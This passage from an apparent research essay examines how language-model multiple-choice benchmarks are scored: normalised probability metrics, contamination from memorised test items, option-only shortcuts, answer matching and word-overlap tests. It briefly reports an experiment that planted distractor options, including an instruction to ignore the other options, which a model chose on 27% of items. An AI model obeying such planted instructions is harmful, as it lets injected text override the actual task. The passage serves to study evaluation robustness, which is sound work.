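The numerator is how much the question raises the option's log-probability, as in the PMI correction. The denominator is the most that any question could raise it, because a log-probability can't go above 0. An NPSQ of 0.25 means that the question raised the log-probability by a quarter of the maximum possible amount. The cloze formulation leaves out the list C, so each option's score depends only on its own text and the question.

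The first two options in this example come from the earlier section on normalising, where a distractor gained 5 points by repeating the prompt. The third is "Hello, everyone.", which Cho and colleagues put in real tests. The log-probabilities are invented.

| | Right answer, a paraphrase | Distractor, repeats the question | "Hello, everyone." |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability without the question | −22 | −19 | −8 |
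| Log-probability with the question | −16 | −12 | −9 |
| Change | +6 | +7 | −1 |
| NPSQ | 6/22 = 0.27 | 7/19 = 0.37 | −1/8 = −0.13 |

The greeting has the highest raw probability because it is common in any context, but NPSQ ranks it last because the question makes it less likely. In the real experiment, Cho and colleagues replaced one distractor in each HellaSwag item with the greeting. Under raw scoring, Llama 3.1 8B chose the greeting 93% of the time, and its accuracy fell by 54 points. Under NPSQ, it almost never chose the greeting.

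The model chose a longer greeting, designed to get a high average score per token, 41% of the time on ARC when the researchers divided scores by length. Again, NPSQ was almost unaffected, but it was less reliable when the prompt listed the options and the planted option was an instruction to ignore the others. The model chose that instruction on 27% of MMLU items under ordinary scoring and 10% under NPSQ.

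However, NPSQ picks the wrong answer in the table above because, like the PMI correction, it counts copying as part of the question's effect. Without the 5 points from repeated words, the distractor's NPSQ would be 2/19, or 0.11, and the metric would pick the right answer. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because the planted options were all unrelated to the questions.

A high NPSQ could therefore come from word matching. Copying may matter less when the prompt lists the options, because the prompt then contains each option's words with or without the question. Cho and colleagues didn't test this. They could have added a wrong option made of words from the question and checked how often NPSQ selected it.

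### Cues in the options, or memory of the test

A model that does well without the question may have been trained on the test items, which is called contamination. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Question Really Matter?* that contamination is the main reason models can answer from the options alone. They tested 17 open models on six benchmarks. InternLM-2.5-7B, for example, got 74.9% of HellaSwag right from the options alone, compared with 89.2% when it also had the prompts.

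Shuffling the options had almost no effect, so the models weren't relying on position. But replacing the distractors with wrong options from other items in the same subject lowered Qwen2-72B's options-only score on MMLU from 48.8% to 35.3%. Cao and colleagues suspected that models had memorised particular combinations of options. Another possibility is that the models were comparing the options, as in the 2024 experiments, and the original distractors made the right answer easier to spot.

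The researchers tested memory more directly by training models on benchmark items. The more items a model had trained on, the better it answered without seeing the questions, with correlations above 0.9 on all three benchmarks. Training could also have taught the models general cues, so the researchers trained models on 15 subjects from CMMLU, a Chinese test similar to MMLU, and tested them on those subjects and 15 others.

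| Percent correct from options only | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU, trained subjects | 30.8 | 63.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU, other subjects | 27.7 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, CMMLU, trained subjects | 33.3 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, CMMLU, other subjects | 32.0 | 34.4 |

Most of the improvement was specific to the items the model had seen, although the 9-point rise in the other MMLU subjects suggests that it also learned some general cues. The experiment shows that contamination can produce high options-only scores, but not how much of an existing model's score comes from contamination, because people outside the developer usually don't know what was in the training data.

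Cao and colleagues also used the idea to detect contamination. Their detector shuffles an item's options four times and flags the item if the model finds the right answer at least twice without the question. If the model guessed independently each time, the detector would flag 26% of four-option items. To test the detector, they trained Llama 2 7B on 5,000 HellaSwag items and mixed these with 5,000 MMLU items that it hadn't trained on. The detector flagged 85% of the HellaSwag items, and 76% of the items it flagged were from HellaSwag. But HellaSwag's options contain far stronger cues than MMLU's, so the model may have found the right answers partly from these cues and not only from memory. Unseen HellaSwag items would have been a better comparison.

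*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* comes to a different conclusion about HellaSwag. The researchers removed the prompt or replaced it with Latin filler text, and found that on average 68% of the models' choices stayed the same without the prompt. They argue that memory can't be the main cause, because many of the unchanged choices were wrong. This is persuasive for a small model such as Pythia 1B, which made the same wrong choice on 39% of items and the same right choice on 32%. It is much less persuasive for Qwen 2.5 32B, which made the same right choice on 67% of items and the same wrong choice on only 3% when it answered by label.

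HellaSwag contains cues that a model could use without having seen the items in training. A Gemini model that checked all 10,042 public validation items found language errors in the distractors of 68.6% of items and in the right answers of 24.1%. It labelled 85.1% of items as having implausible distractors. Contamination and cues can both raise a model's score, and neither study measured how much each contributes in the models that people use.

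The researchers released their checks as a software package called BenCheck and ran it on other benchmarks with Gemma 3 12B:

| Percent correct | With the prompt | Without it | With Latin filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 79.2 | 64.6 | 52.3 |
| WinoGrande | 58.9 | 49.8 | 49.0 |
| PIQA | 86.4 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| Global PIQA, English items | 84.6 | 79.7 | 70.0 |

Filler text lowered scores more than an empty prompt did, so how important the prompt appears depends on what replaces it. On PIQA, including the goal adds 9 points compared with an empty prompt and 15 compared with filler. Understanding the goal and matching its words would both contribute to that gain. The same is true of WinoGrande. The model scores no better than chance there without the prompt, which rules out cues in the options, but all of its lead over guessing when it has the prompt could still come from matching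 words.

BenCheck also looks at option lengths, positions and grammar, and at what happens when "none of the above" replaces the right answer. It doesn't check for words shared between the prompt and the options, although counting them would take less computation than any of the tests that require a model.

### When guessing the question is harmless

*BenchMarker*, the 2026 toolkit that Balepur and colleagues used to compare ten models, treats only some correct answers reached from the options alone as a flaw. In the soda can item from the first section, a model may choose the only drink, or it may work out that the question is probably about recycling. Balepur and colleagues consider the first strategy a problem but the second fairly harmless, because the model ends up answering the right question.

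To distinguish items with a shortcut from items whose question can be inferred from the options, the toolkit asks GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the question. If most of them choose correctly, another model judges whether the guessed question matches the real one. The toolkit counts the item as having a shortcut only if the questions don't match. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 82% of these judgements.

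The difference is large on TruthfulQA, where the share of items with an apparent shortcut falls from 83% to 6%. But a model could also guess the question correctly because it remembers the item. The toolkit's web search found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so some of the supposedly harmless cases may be due to contamination. Even a guess that doesn't rely on memory is a problem for anyone testing whether a model reads the question, since the model would answer correctly without doing so.

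The study also provides some evidence about whether models use the remaining shortcuts. Across the 12 benchmarks, models averaged 73% accuracy on items with a shortcut and 77% on the others. If the models had relied heavily on the shortcuts, the items with them should have been easier, unless they were harder in other ways. Removing these items also left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Like the contrast set, this suggests that a shortcut may be available without much effect on a ranking.

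One of the 19 writing rules in *BenchMarker* covers right answers that repeat words from the question. Removing items that broke at least two of the rules moved some models by up to two places in the ranking. This test combined all the rules, so the change can't be attributed to repeated words specifically.

### Taking the options away

In answer matching, the model under test receives only the question and writes an answer. A second model then receives the question, this answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. Because the model under test receives no options, it can't compare them or choose the one that looks most like the question.

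Chandak and colleagues compared answer matching with other methods on hard questions from MATH, where a program can check the answers exactly. They measured each method's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

| Method | Agreement with the exact check |
| --- | --- |
| Answer matching, small Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
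| DeepSeek-V3 judging answers without a reference | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze formulation | 0.07 |

Most errors in the multiple-choice results were items where the model chose the right option but couldn't produce the answer by itself. Judging each option separately gave almost the same overall accuracy as answer matching, about 50% against 52%. But the two methods often marked different questions correct (their agreement was 0.43), so overall accuracy can look plausible even when many individual marks are wrong.

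For questions with answers in ordinary language, the researchers graded 800 responses by hand on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When recent models judged whether a response matched the correct answer, they agreed with the human graders about as often as two human graders agreed with each other. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by over 20% when models had to write their own answers, and some models changed places in the rankings. Testing this way cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

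Answer matching works only if the question has one right answer and makes sense without the options. More than half of the questions did not meet this requirement. It would also rule out much of PIQA, where a question such as how to make an outdoor pillow has many good answers. aNLI has the same problem, because a model could give a third explanation better than either option.

Surface similarity could also mislead the second model, which might accept a wrong answer because it shares words with the reference. The high agreement with human graders suggests that this is rare for ordinary responses, but the study didn't test answers written to fool the second model.

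In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) keep the options but replace the letters with identical dashes. The model writes out its answer, and an embedding model finds the closest option. The method guards against preferences for particular letters and against copying the pattern of answers in the solved examples. To test it, they wrote 1,000 questions and options out of random words, so that no option could be right except by chance. Under the usual method, some models scored over 95% by picking up the pattern of answers in the examples. With the dashes, several fell close to 25%. The change would not remove a preference for options that resemble the question, because the model still sees every option before it writes.

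### Being right every time

Testers can also check whether a model still answers correctly when they repeat a question or change its details. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the prompts form 136 groups of four. Each group has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout.

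The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. The researchers also counted how many groups of prompts each model solved, meaning that it answered every variation correctly on every repeat. The five models solved 85.8% of the groups on average, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 92.4%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, which resembles adversarial filtering with several adversaries. The scores therefore do not estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

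Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and the example prompts have no options to choose from, so surface similarity is unlikely to explain much of the result. But the scoring rule would be useful in a multiple-choice test. Suppose a tester writes two versions of an item, one where the right answer shares more words with the question and one where the distractor does. A model that picks the option with more shared words gets one version right, which earns half the points under ordinary scoring but none if it must get both right.

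### Changing only the shared words

Versions of an item that change the wording but keep the meaning of each option would test directly for word matching. For example, an invented item could have the goal "Remove a wine stain from a carpet" and keep the meaning of each option the same in every version.

| Version | Right answer | Distractor | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap favours the right answer | Blot the stain with soda water | Scrub the spot into the rug | 1/6 − 0 = 0.17 |
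| Equal overlap | Blot the spot with soda water | Scrub the spot into the rug | 0 |
| Overlap favours the distractor | Blot the spot with soda water | Scrub the stain into the carpet | 0 − 2/5 = −0.40 |

Someone who understands the goal should give the same answer to every version. If a model's accuracy falls from the first version to the second, the shared word was probably helping the model. If accuracy falls again in the third, shared words can also lead the model to a wrong answer.

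The easiest way to get items with equal overlap is to select them from an existing benchmark by counting words. PIQA should provide plenty. The resulting test is smaller, and the selected items may be easier or harder than the rest for reasons other than overlap. Trichelair and colleagues did something similar for word association in Winograd items, but used annotators instead of word counts.

Rewording the options avoids this problem because each item is compared with its own original version. It takes more work, since someone has to check that every new option means the same as the old one. Language models can't yet be trusted to reword options without that check. When Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, a Claude Sonnet model and a large Qwen model to correct writing errors in TruthfulQA, the models introduced new errors in 56% to 68% of the items. Replacing a single word is simpler,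 so the error rate might be lower. The synonym test that Branco and colleagues ran in 2021 didn't specifically target words shared with the prompt.

High-overlap distractors need the most care, because adding words from the question can accidentally make a wrong option right. MCTest has such distractors, and HANS applies the same idea to sentence pairs. Neither pairs each distractor with a version that means the same but shares fewer words, which a tester would need to isolate the effect of word overlap on multiple-choice items.

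Rewording can also change how natural an option sounds. "Scrub the stain into the carpet" may be more common English than "Scrub the spot into the rug". A choices-only test can control for this. Suppose the rewording makes a model choose the distractor 8 points more often when the goal is shown and 3 points more often when the goal is hidden. Only the remaining 5 points could come from words shared with the goal.

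The test would have to be fairly large. If rewording 1,000 items turned 60 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy would fall by 4 points. The standard error would be about 0.9 points, so the drop would be unlikely to be chance. With 100 items and the same proportions, the standard error would be about 2.8 points and the result would be inconclusive.

A version with random words would require no writing. A tester could take the nonsense questions from *ABCD*, remove the solved examples and copy two words from each question into one randomly chosen option. If shared words had no effect on the model's choice among four options, it would choose that option 25% of the time. A higher rate would show that the model tends to match words when it has no other basis for choosing. The tester would still need items like the one about the carpet to find out whether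 the model also does this when it could understand the question.
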